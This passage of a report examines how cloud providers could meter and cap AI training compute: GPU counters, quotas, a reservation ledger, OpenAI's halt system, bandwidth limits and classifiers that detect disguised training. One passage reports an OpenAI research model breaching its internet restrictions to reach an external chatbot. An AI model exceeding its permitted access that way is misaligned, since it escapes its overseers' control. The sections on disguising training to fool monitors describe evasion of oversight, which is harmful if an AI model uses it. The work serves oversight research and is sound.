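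Detailed profiling slows jobs far more. Nsight Compute, a tool for studying individual kernels, adds 1,200% to 5,300% to running time, according to Rahman and Tajdari, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. NVIDIA notes that the overhead depends heavily on the number and type of measurements. A narrower selection adds less, but no provider could run such a tool on every customer's job.

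DCGM's counters are a reasonable compromise. They include tensor activity, and NVIDIA says their overhead is low enough for continuous monitoring. DCGM reads them once a second by default and can read them up to ten times a second. They require administrator rights on the server.

The main practical problem is gaps in the readings. DCGM and programmers' profiling tools compete for the same counters, so NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM while someone uses a profiler. The pause affects every GPU that the same DCGM service monitors, usually the whole server, and the readings are blank until someone resumes collection. A log that stores blanks as zeros will show a busy chip as idle. To calculate an upper bound, the operator should assume that the chip ran at its peak during the gap. If a chip averages 40% utilisation for 50 minutes and its readings are blank for the other ten, the upper bound for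 the hour's average is 50%.

Some older chips produce false zeros too. They can't read every counter at once, so DCGM alternates between groups of counters, and at high sampling rates it returns zeros for some. On an NVIDIA V100, for instance, DCGM can't collect multiprocessor activity and tensor activity together. Operators can avoid the false zeros by requesting fewer counters or reading them less often.

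Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, describe GPM, an alternative within NVML. GPM samples continuously running counters at the start and end of an interval and calculates the average over that interval, so it doesn't miss short bursts of work. The interval must last at least a tenth of a second. They saw no interference with DCGM or NVIDIA's profilers, which would remove one common cause of gaps.

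Storage adds some cost at scale. Recording nine metrics every second on each of 20,000 chips produces about 15.6 billion values a day. Hourly averages reduce that to 4.3 million, which is enough to calculate total compute. A provider could keep the averages with its hourly log entry, along with the share of each hour that the readings covered, and delete the per-second data sooner.

### What disappears on a bare-metal server

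All of these meters run in the operating system or depend on a driver there. When a tenant rents a bare-metal server and administers it alone, the provider loses access to most of them:

| Reading | Provider runs the host | Tenant runs a bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|
| Hours the server was allocated | Available | Available |
| Server power and temperature | Available | Available from the management controller or power equipment |
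| Network traffic | Available | Available outside the server, but not between chips inside it |
| Processes and control groups | Available | Lost |
| Which container or job holds each chip | Available | Lost, unless the provider runs the orchestrator |
| GPU utilisation, memory use and clock speed | Available | Lost, unless an agent on the server reports them |
| Tensor activity and number format | Available | Lost, unless an agent on the server reports them |

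A provider often can't see much more in a virtual machine than on bare metal. If it assigns a whole GPU to the virtual machine, the driver runs inside the customer's operating system and the host generally can't read the GPU's counters. Some bare-metal providers can see more than the table suggests. CoreWeave, for example, supplies the operating-system image and the drivers, so it could easily include a monitoring agent.

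NVIDIA offers such an agent. According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, it records a machine's details at enrolment and then sends regular DCGM readings. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that customers install and manage it themselves, that it can't disable a chip, and that operators can decline to take part. A provider could require the agent in the rental contract, but the tenant would still administer the machine it runs on. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if nobody can switch off or forge the readings.

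Without these readings, the provider does not know the utilisation or the number format and must use the upper bound from allocated hours. For the earlier customer with 600,000 H100-hours, that bound is about five times the estimate the provider would make if tensor counters showed 16-bit work at 40% utilisation.

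## Limiting jobs before they start and stopping them at the cap

Most existing limits on jobs restrict how many chips a customer can hold at once. A cap on training compute has to limit the total used over weeks or months. It also has to stop a job already running, which many of these limits can't do.

### The limits a job meets before it runs

The first limit is usually the provider's quota on the account, which sets how many machines of a given type the customer may hold at once. If a job would exceed the quota, the provider refuses to allocate the machines. A customer that wants more has to request them, and the provider can then ask what they are for.

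Like a limit on a cluster's FLOP/s, this kind of quota doesn't cap total compute. A customer who runs a quota of 1,024 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The quota does guarantee some time for review, because those chips would need about 114 days to reach the threshold even at their full 16-bit peak.

Many providers also let customers set a spending budget. Often the provider only sends a warning when spending passes a chosen amount, and the machines keep running unless the customer has set up something to stop them. The warning may also come late, since billing data can be a day old.

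After the provider supplies the machines, the cluster applies its own limits. In Kubernetes, the control plane checks each request before accepting it, which is called admission control. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* describes a quota that an administrator sets on a namespace, for example four GPUs. If a new pod would take the namespace above four, the control plane rejects it with an error that names the limit. A finished pod no longer counts toward the quota, so the team can then start another.

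Changing the quota has no effect on pods that already exist. Cutting it to zero blocks new jobs but doesn't stop a running job that is about to cross a threshold. Anyone who can edit the quota can raise it, so Kubernetes advises administrators to restrict who may change or delete it.

An administrator can also set a Kubernetes quota that counts only pods with no deadline. If this quota is zero, every pod in the namespace must have a maximum running time. This is useful for a cumulative cap, because a job's maximum compute use can be calculated only if its running time is limited.

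When a queue's quota is full, Kueue makes new jobs wait instead of rejecting them. In an example from Verda, a GPU cloud, a user submits twelve jobs that need eight GPUs each to a queue with a quota of 16 GPUs. Two jobs start, ten wait, and Kueue admits another whenever one finishes, until all twelve have run. If each job takes ten days, the quota spreads the work over 60 days but doesn't reduce the total of 23,040 accelerator-hours.

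Kueue's *Cluster Queue* explains that administrators can group queues so that one can exceed its quota by borrowing what another isn't using. In its example, a team with a quota of 9 processors can use 21 at once when a team with a quota of 12 is idle. A borrowing limit of 1 would hold the first team to 10. Kueue can also evict running jobs to make room for others, but it doesn't evict them because a team has used too much in total.

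SchedMD's *Resource Limits* describes two Slurm limits, one on the GPUs that a group may hold at once and another on the total accelerator-minutes that its jobs may use. When a group reaches the second limit, Slurm kills its running GPU jobs and starts no new ones. Of these standard tools, this limit comes closest to a compute cap, although the administrator has to convert FLOP into minutes. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 17 million H100-minutes at full 16-bit peak, or 42 million at 40% utilisation.

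Slurm also has a "safe" mode that starts a job only if the job could run to its time limit without exceeding the total. Slurm then never kills that job for reaching a limit, even if an administrator later lowers the limit.

Slurm doesn't enforce a cumulative cap until an administrator turns enforcement on. It also reduces recorded use over time, so that past use doesn't count against a team forever. With a half-life of seven days, a team that runs 1,000 GPUs continuously never has more than about 242,000 accelerator-hours on record, so a cap of 250,000 would never take effect. An administrator who wants a true total has to turn off both this decay and any periodic reset.

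The total may also update too late to stop running jobs. Nielsen (2023), in *Terminating Jobs based on GrpTRESMins*, replied to another Slurm user whose tests showed the total changing only when a job ended. Slurm started no new jobs after the limit was reached, but it didn't stop the running ones. Nielsen believed Slurm worked this way, which contradicts SchedMD's description. The exchange is more than three years old, but an operator should test a cap on a small job before relying on it.

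| Limit | What it restricts | What happens to a new job | What happens to a running job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's account quota | Machines held at once | The provider refuses it | It continues |
| Budget alert | Spending | It starts | It usually continues |
| Kubernetes quota | GPUs held at once in a namespace | The control plane rejects its pods | It continues |
| Kueue quota | GPUs held at once by a queue | It waits | It continues unless another job displaces it |
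| Slurm limit on GPUs | GPUs held at once by a group | It waits | It continues |
| Slurm limit on accelerator-minutes | Total use by a group | Slurm doesn't start it | Slurm kills it, except in "safe" mode |

### A ledger for total compute

A cumulative cap can work like a hotel's deposit on a credit card. The hotel reserves the most that the guest might spend and releases whatever is left at the end. For a training job, the ledger would work as follows:

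1. The developer states the type and number of accelerators and the job's maximum running time.
2. The ledger calculates the job's worst-case compute with the hardware formula.
3. It adds this to the compute that earlier jobs have used and the compute that running jobs have reserved. If the sum is within the cap, it records the new reservation and admits the job.
4. As the job runs, the ledger moves measured compute from "reserved" to "used".
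5. When the job ends, the ledger refunds the rest of the reservation.

Suppose a developer has a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and has used 6 × 10²³, leaving 4 × 10²³. It asks to run 1,024 H100s for ten days. The job passes if it is counted at 40% utilisation, which gives 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but fails if it is counted at full 16-bit peak, which gives 8.8 × 10²³.

A ledger that uses full peak will reject many jobs that would have stayed within the cap. But if it uses 40% and the job achieves 55%, the developer finishes with a total of 1.08 × 10²⁴, 8% over the cap. The ledger could instead use the developer's own prediction of utilisation, but a developer near its cap has a reason to predict a low figure.

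Shorter reservations solve most of this problem. The ledger can reserve one hour at full peak, measure the compute the job used, release the unused compute and reserve the next hour. The table shows this for the same job at 40% true utilisation.

| Reservation | FLOP reserved at a time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days at 40% | 3.5 × 10²³ | The job starts and finishes |
| Ten days at full peak | 8.8 × 10²³ | The job never starts |
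| One day at full peak, with refunds | 8.8 × 10²² | The job stops after nine days |
| One hour at full peak, with refunds | 3.6 × 10²¹ | The job starts and finishes |
| One hour at full peak, without refunds | 3.6 × 10²¹ | The job stops after about 4.6 days |

With daily reservations, the job stops a day early because it has 8.5 × 10²² FLOP left and needs to reserve slightly more than that. The last row shows the result if the provider can't measure utilisation, as on a bare-metal server that the tenant runs. The provider can then return FLOP to the cap for hours that the tenant gives back, but not for arithmetic that the chips could have done and didn't. Tenants therefore have a reason to accept the provider's monitoring agent, since it would let them do more than twice as much computation under the same cap.

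The ledger also has to check the balance and record the reservation in a single step. Otherwise, two jobs that each need 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP would both pass if they were checked at the same moment, even if the balance covered only one. A restarted job needs a new reservation but should keep the same run number, so that the model's total includes both attempts. If the developer splits a run among several accounts, a ledger for one account will not count the compute used through the others.

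Operators could connect such a ledger to Kueue through a custom check that requests a reservation before a job starts. Kueue's *Admission* explains that Kueue first reserves a job's quota, then starts the job only when all extra checks, including user-written ones, have passed. If a check permanently rejects the job, Kueue releases the quota and deactivates the job until someone reactivates it. Slurm's "safe" mode already makes similar reservations in accelerator-minutes, but it reserves the job's full time at the start and does not account for utilisation.

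The ledger could in principle be on the chip. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which small security blocks on the accelerator store a usage allowance that falls with each authorised computation. Ten thousand of these blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose a ban on runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, want tamper-proof caps that halt the chip automatically. Ansari found no working prototypes and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the chips are in use.

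Even a perfect allowance would limit the compute used by each chip, not by each model. Dividing the remaining 4 × 10²³ FLOP among 1,024 chips gives each chip 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but the chips can't detect whether that compute is used for one model or ten. Someone would still have to keep a record of the compute used across the whole run.

### Stopping a run

The developer should get a warning before the job is stopped. Warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, which Egan and Heim propose, give some developers much more time than others. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and 40% utilisation, a job on 1,024 H100s goes from 80% to 100% of the cap in 5.7 days, while a job on 20,000 does so in seven hours. A warning based on the time left at the current rate would be more useful.

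The developer then saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other values it needs to resume training. SageMaker's two minutes may be too short for a large model. The weights of a model with 671 billion parameters take up about 1.3 terabytes in 16-bit numbers, so saving them in two minutes requires writing 11 gigabytes per second. The other values usually take up even more space. It is safer to save regularly during the run, because the final checkpoint then matters much less.

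If a training run stops below the cap, the developer can normally keep the last checkpoint, because a ban on training above the cap gives no reason to destroy a model that stayed below it. The developer can then continue training from that checkpoint elsewhere, so the checkpoint should come with a record of the compute already used to train it.

After the checkpoint, the orchestrator cancels the job. It typically signals the program to exit and kills it if it keeps running. If the tenant runs the orchestrator, the provider can't rely on it to cancel the job and has to stop the machines. The provider can shut down a virtual machine or, on bare metal, use the server's separate controller to stop the host. Either action erases whatever the program hadn't saved.

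Cutting the network between servers is gentler than shutting them down. A run spread across 125 servers soon stalls because they can't exchange gradients, but they keep what is in memory. If the stop was a mistake, the provider can restore the connection, and the program may be able to continue. Each server can still train a small model on its own, but a server with eight H100s at 40% utilisation performs only about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a day. A provider could cut the network first and shut the machines down an hour later if nobody has resolved the matter.

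Someone needs the authority to override a stop, because meters are sometimes wrong. Neither the customer nor the salesperson who manages the customer's account should have it. It would be sensible to require approval from two people in different departments and to record their reasons. The override should raise the cap by a stated amount instead of turning it off, so that the ledger keeps counting. If the cap is a legal limit, the regulator should have to agree. When a company trains on its own cluster, someone outside the company should have to approve any increase.

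Changing how usage is counted can weaken a cap as much as changing the cap itself. Slurm lets an administrator count some jobs' time at a reduced rate or not at all, and a job whose time isn't counted will never reach a limit. The operator should log changes to these rates and have someone other than the administrator review them.

### Overshoot and OpenAI's halt system

A running job continues to compute while the meter reports, someone decides what to do and the machines shut down:

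overshoot = FLOP/s × (metering delay + decision time + shutdown time)

At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s add about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP for every hour of delay in stopping a job. This is only 0.3% of the EU's threshold but almost 3% of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, so the operator has to allow for it in advance. With a possible 30% error in the estimate, staying under a 10²⁴ FLOP cap means stopping when the meter reads 7.7 × 10²³. Allowing for an hour's delay lowers that to about 7.4 × 10²³.

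Hourly reservations remove most of the overshoot because the ledger already includes the most compute the job could use in the current hour. The machines stop when the hour ends unless the ledger approves another, so the provider only has to allow for the time they take to shut down.

OpenAI has reduced the shutdown time for some of its own work to less than a minute. Its *Control Room*, published on 9 November 2026, describes a central system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. The company gave the same figure in a broader safety statement on 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the same safeguards keep training offline and automatically stop a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

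*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an ID from Control Room when it starts. The job sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, whenever it needs model output. The engine then checks whether the job may continue and rejects the request if someone has halted it. A halt can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system uses a cache to help handle the volume of requests. OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code changes often and varies between teams. If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject every request.

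OpenAI uses Control Room internally to respond to safety and security concerns, not to cap compute, and its description doesn't mention a limit on total FLOP. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that a halted job may keep running without model output. The job could therefore continue to hold its accelerators. A reinforcement-learning run would soon stall, because it needs new answers from the model to learn from. Pre-training doesn't need them, so Control Room probably wouldn't stop it. But a compute cap could use the same design, with a job ID and a central check that doesn't depend on the job's own code.

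The 35 seconds also begin only after someone decides to stop the job. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached an external chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run didn't stop automatically, and staff shut it down about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said there had been confusion about whether the run should have stopped.

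A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a procedure meant to limit such delays. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, it expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the order to pause comes an hour after the finding.

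| Delay | Example | FLOP added by 20,000 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | Control Room's maximum after an order | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 2 minutes | SageMaker's time to save and exit | 9.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 1 hour | OpenAI's alert and decision times together | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 2.5 hours | The manual shutdown in September | 7.1 × 10²² |
| 24 hours | A day-old billing report | 6.8 × 10²³ |

Shutting down a job in less than 35 seconds would hardly reduce the overshoot if the decision to stop it still takes an hour. A compute cap should need less human judgement than a safety alert, because the ledger only has to compare two numbers. The operator can agree the rule with the customer beforehand and let the system stop the job automatically, leaving people to handle appeals.

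### Limits on bandwidth between machines

Another proposal would have the operator limit how fast groups of accelerators can exchange data, so that they can answer users' requests but can't efficiently work together on a large training run. This wouldn't require counting their FLOP.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much bandwidth training and inference need for DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters. At each training step, a group of accelerators holding one copy of the model has to send about 1.3 terabytes of gradients and receive the same amount. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about 260 gigabytes per second in total. During inference, a group of 72 GPUs might produce 720,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, that is about 1.4 megabytes per second, less than a hundred-thousandth of what training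 needs.

They also tested the idea on two servers with two A100s each. Ordinary training of two small language models sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to training, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. They concluded that a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

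Some training methods need much less communication. In DiLoCo, each server trains on its own for many steps before sharing its results. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor still detected the run, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

A hard limit seems weaker than the monitor here. At 1 megabyte per second, 10 terabytes would take 116 days to send but 100 gigabytes only about 28 hours, so the limit would slow this kind of training far less than the ordinary kind. The alert for more than 2 gigabytes of traffic in an hour is a useful addition, since a link running constantly at the limit carries 3.6 gigabytes in that time.

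Results from four GPUs and small models are still weak evidence of what would happen in a data centre. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their prototype would be trivial to fool, because the company under inspection runs the software that measures its traffic. A compute provider is in a better position because it can set the limit in network equipment that the tenant doesn't control. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite another 2026 prototype, by Amodo, that limits bandwidth with separate network processors in the servers.

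The method also assumes that the developer updates all the weights of a large model. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and low-rank adaptation updates few weights, so both may need much less bandwidth. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left these cases for later work. This is probably the most important gap, given how much developers now gain from reinforcement learning.

Bandwidth limits could help a provider enforcing a compute cap to reserve some groups of machines for inference and leave them out of the training ledger. The limits don't affect training within a group, so the size of each group matters. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, 72 B200s would take about six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and nearly five years to reach 10²⁵. Exempting groups of this size is therefore reasonable under the EU's threshold but risky under the strictest proposed ban.

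### The cost of false stops

A false stop can destroy a lot of work. Suppose a meter counts some hours twice and the ledger stops a job on 1,024 H100s after nine days. If the developer hasn't saved a checkpoint, it loses about 221,000 accelerator-hours, worth $442,000 at $2 per hour. If it saves one every half-hour, it loses at most 512 accelerator-hours, or about $1,000. In either case, it also pays about $2,000 for each hour the chips stay idle. For 20,000 chips, the idle cost would be $40,000 per hour.

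Bandwidth limits can cause false stops too. Loading a model onto the machines before inference exceeded Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 megabyte per second. They suggest allowing rare bursts, or first sending the weights to a trusted server that checks them. Image generation stayed only slightly below the limit, so a busier service might exceed it without training anything.

There is little public evidence on how often halt systems make mistakes. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have led to a stop. The company has said more about the effects of deliberate pauses. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in summer 2026, and it writes that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.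 A ledger of accelerator-hours would use far less, because it doesn't need to examine what a model is doing.

If the ledger fails, every customer's jobs could stop at once. Despite this risk, Control Room refuses all requests when it fails, which makes sense if the danger is a model that may be attacking other systems. When a compute ledger fails, the provider can refuse only new jobs and let each running job continue to the end of its reservation, since the ledger has already counted that compute. Longer reservations give the provider more time to repair the ledger, but they also set aside more of each customer's cap. The example job could still finish with six-hour reservations.

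A provider should also stop only the training run that reaches the cap rather than suspend the whole account, since the developer may be serving customers from the same account. This requires the ledger to record which machines belong to the run. If crossing a threshold brings extra duties but no ban, as with the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the provider has no reason to stop the run and can send a notice instead.

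## Telling training apart from other work

A cap on training compute should count only training, but providers meter all accelerator use. Suppose a company serves a chatbot from 20,000 H100s for a year. It uses about 175 million accelerator-hours, which at peak 16-bit throughput gives an upper bound of 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 62 times the EU's threshold, even if the company has trained nothing. An upper bound can show that small customers are under the cap, but for large ones the provider also needs workload classification, which means inferring from usage data whether a job is training, inference or something else.

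Telling training apart from other work matters most on rented servers, where the provider would otherwise have to take the customer's word. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would restrict large training runs but allow inference, so a developer that passed off training as inference would escape the restrictions. Rahman and Tajdari point out that methods for detecting a run split across several providers assume each provider can recognise training on its own machines.

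### What training does to the hardware

Training a model on a text takes about three times as much computation as just running the model on it, because training adds a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer can't avoid this extra work without giving up the weight updates. But the provider doesn't know how many tokens a customer processed. Inference on three times as many tokens may use as much energy as training, so total energy alone can't distinguish the two.

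The order of operations is more distinctive. Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power briefly drops. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured this pattern with a power probe outside a single H200 and used it to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

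Training across many servers also produces regular bursts of network traffic, because the chips exchange gradients at the end of each step. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used these bursts to diagnose slow jobs on a commercial training platform without looking inside them. The software groups chips that exchange data, then merges groups that occupy the same set of servers. From one minute of network records, it found 19 separate jobs among 2,880 GPUs, and the customers confirmed the result. This would help a provider decide which machines belong to one run. The study didn't test whether the software can tell training from inference, because the platform ran only training jobs.

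Serving users is usually less steady. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a day of Microsoft traffic in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests. It also reports that when a day of requests from another service was replayed on eight GPUs, their multiprocessor utilisation averaged only 18.9%.

| Signal | Large-scale training | Serving users | Why it can mislead |
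|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A repeating cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update | Forward passes only | The provider doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed |
| Memory | Holds gradients and other training values as well as the weights | Holds the weights and data from current conversations | Inference software often reserves memory in advance |
| Network | Regular bursts between the same machines | Traffic that follows users' requests | A large model may need several servers for inference too |
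| Power | High for days or weeks, with short dips | Rises and falls with demand | Inference on a large backlog can run at full load all day |

No single reading is enough to tell training apart from other work, so a classifier has to combine several readings and follow them over time. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte of data moved to or from memory. In 101 of them (35%), the intensity was within the range for training.

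### Early classifiers

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released records of 3,430 labelled jobs from a research cluster. The task was to use about a minute of seven GPU readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, to identify which of 26 neural network designs a job used. One of their baselines reached 93% accuracy. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, passed 95% by summarising each job's readings from start to finish.

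Every labelled job was AI training, so these results don't show that anyone could separate training from inference. The test may also have been easier than it looks. A job on several GPUs produced several records, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have split the records at random, so records from the same job could be in both the training and test data.

Heim and colleagues took the Supercloud work as evidence that classification was feasible, but warned that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves with more standardised software than real customers use. They added that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a provider reports false alarms to a regulator.

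The Supercloud results also matter for privacy. If a minute of readings can identify a network's design, it can reveal something about a customer's methods, even though Rahman and Tajdari call such readings privacy-preserving because they contain no code, data or weights.

### The 2026 test of training against inference

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether training can be told apart from other work, as a rule on training requires. They collected their nine NVML readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 disguised as something else, and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

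Their software cuts each run into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 statistics for each, such as average power and how regularly the load repeats. A random forest, which combines the results of 400 decision trees, then estimates the probability that the window shows training. The version they propose for actual use first checks whether the work is AI at all, and if so, then checks whether it is training. The second check uses patterns over time and ignores absolute levels of power and memory use, so it depends less on the particular chip.

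The classifier was 98.2% accurate. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Shortening the windows to five seconds hardly changed the accuracy.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware if its training data was varied enough. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it classified at least 99% of undisguised work correctly. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A provider should therefore collect examples from several types of chip.

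### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they designed disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses and retrained it on the results. After retraining, it detected every kind of disguise it had seen. In a harder test, they left one kind out of the training data and checked whether the classifier still detected it.

| Broad class of disguise | Detected by a classifier trained only on undisguised work | Detected after retraining, with that kind left out |
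|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

A classifier trained only on honest customers' workloads is therefore a poor defence, but training it on many disguises usually lets it recognise new ones too. The exception is when a developer knows how the classifier works, which Rahman and Tajdari describe as a disaster scenario, equivalent to stealing the classifier from the regulator. They released theirs publicly so that others could try to defeat it, so a provider that used it unchanged would start out in that scenario. The provider would do better to train its own version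 on its own machines, keep it confidential and not show customers their scores.

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also slowed training by 28% to 69%. At 69%, a developer needs more than three times as many accelerator-hours for the same training, and all of them appear in the provider's billing records. A cap on total accelerator-hours would therefore allow a developer less training if it disguised the work.

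### From eight chips to a frontier cluster

The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, an average of five minutes of GPU time each. The earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 70 million accelerator-hours, roughly 600,000 times as much. Each run used at most eight GPUs on a single server, and the largest model Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters. The near-complete detection on multi-GPU servers is based on tests of only four designs of disguise. It doesn't show how well the classifier would work on thousands of servers, where the traffic between them, the failures and the division of work all differ.

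The explanation for the multi-GPU result is also uncertain. Rahman and Tajdari attribute it partly to traffic over the fast links between chips, but none of their nine counters measures those links. The classifier must have picked up indirect effects, such as those on power or on traffic to the server's main processor, and these may differ in a larger system.

They expect large-scale training to remain distinctive because its chips have to communicate so much. This seems right for ordinary pre-training, and Jiang and colleagues found regular traffic on jobs with 1,024 GPUs, which supports it. False alarms are harder to predict because the test had no inference service with many simultaneous users and no large data-processing jobs, both of which are common in data centres. It also left out AMD and Huawei chips, Google's TPUs and disguises that use custom low-level GPU code. A provider should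 measure the false-positive rate on its own customers' declared work before it relies on the published rate of 3.06%.

### When most jobs aren't training

Even if the published rates held, most flags could be wrong. If a provider had 100 undeclared training jobs among 10,000 other jobs, the classifier would flag about 99 of the training jobs and about 306 of the others, so only 24% of the 405 flags would be correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97% of flags were correct because well over half of the runs were training.

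The result depends heavily on the alarm level, the score at which the classifier raises a flag. The last two rows of this table use assumed rates to illustrate stricter and looser settings:

| Case | Training jobs flagged | Other jobs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates | 99 | 306 | 24% |
| Disguises that the classifier detects 43% of the time | 43 | 306 | 12% |
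| Stricter: 90% detected, 0.3% false alarms | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Looser: 99.9% detected, 10% false alarms | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

A size filter would remove most of the false alarms. If only 200 of the 10,000 other jobs use enough accelerator-hours that they could reach the threshold, the published rate gives about six false alarms instead of 306. Heim and colleagues recommend such a filter because the vast majority of a provider's jobs are far too small to be frontier training. The filter helps less with a low threshold such as 10²² FLOP, because many more jobs pass it.

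The example also assumes one decision per job, but the published rates are for 30-second windows, and an hour contains 120 of them. If a provider flagged a job whenever any one window looked like training, and the errors were independent, about 98% of ordinary jobs would be flagged within an hour. In practice the errors probably cluster in certain kinds of job, so fewer customers would be affected, but the same ones would be flagged repeatedly. Combining the scores over a day or longer makes more sense, since a run large enough to matter lasts for weeks.

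### Reinforcement learning

Rahman and Tajdari's list of training runs includes no reinforcement learning, which is hard to classify as either training or inference. The model learns from answers it generates itself, and generating them is physically inference. Gao and colleagues found that generation took more than 70% of the time when they trained two models to act as agents, although they measured only five steps of each run.

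Later training can also be a large part of a model's total compute. The software company Cursor built its coding model Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning. It reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that the model's later training used more compute than the pre-training of its base model.

The signals a classifier receives depend on how the developer arranges the work. Many systems generate outputs on one group of chips and update weights on another because, as *OrchestrRL* (2026) explains, memory speed limits generation while arithmetic limits the weight updates. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes training a model to operate computers on 512 H200s for about five days, with half the servers updating weights and half generating. A classifier that judged each chip separately would probably label the generating half as inference. A ledger based on those labels would leave out about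 30,700 of the run's 61,440 accelerator-hours.

Other arrangements make the boundary even less clear. *CTRL* (2026) runs generation and weight updates on the same chips at the same time, which kept four H100s active 96% of the time, compared with 83% when two chips did each task. Gao and colleagues generate answers on spare capacity in chips that are also serving customers, possibly in another data centre. Cursor serves versions of its model to real users and learns from their use, so the same answer is both a product and training data.

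The law may count work that looks like inference as training. The European Commission applies its broad definition of training compute only when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. That definition would seem to include compute used to generate answers. For other general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to weight updates. Compute used to generate answers might therefore count towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold but not the 10²³ one.

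Leaving out generation can substantially lower the total. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, while learning from it takes about 6. If the developer learns once from every answer, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic, even if it takes most of the time. If the developer generates four answers of similar length for each one it learns from, the share rises to 57%. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) calculates compute separately for generation, weight updates and the reward model, and developers should log it that way too.

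Converting accelerator-hours to FLOP also requires a different utilisation assumption for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pre-training. A provider that assumed 40% for a reinforcement-learning run would overstate the run's compute by a factor of two to eight.

It is probably best to classify the whole run instead of each chip. The machines that do the training regularly send updated weights to the machines that generate answers. Gao and colleagues compress these transfers heavily, but still allow up to 20 seconds for one over a 20-gigabit-per-second link, enough to carry 50 gigabytes. A provider that sees this pattern could count both groups of machines as training until the developer shows otherwise. The pattern also matters for machines reserved for inference and left out of the training ledger, because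 they could be generating answers for a training run elsewhere. If the two groups are with different providers, each may see too little to connect them.

### Setting the alarm and following up a flag

A provider can change the alarm level without retraining the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari suggest a sensitive setting for a regulator looking for secret training and a less sensitive one for a provider that wants to avoid falsely accusing customers. The choice should depend on the harm from a missed run, the harm from a false alarm and how many flags the staff can review.

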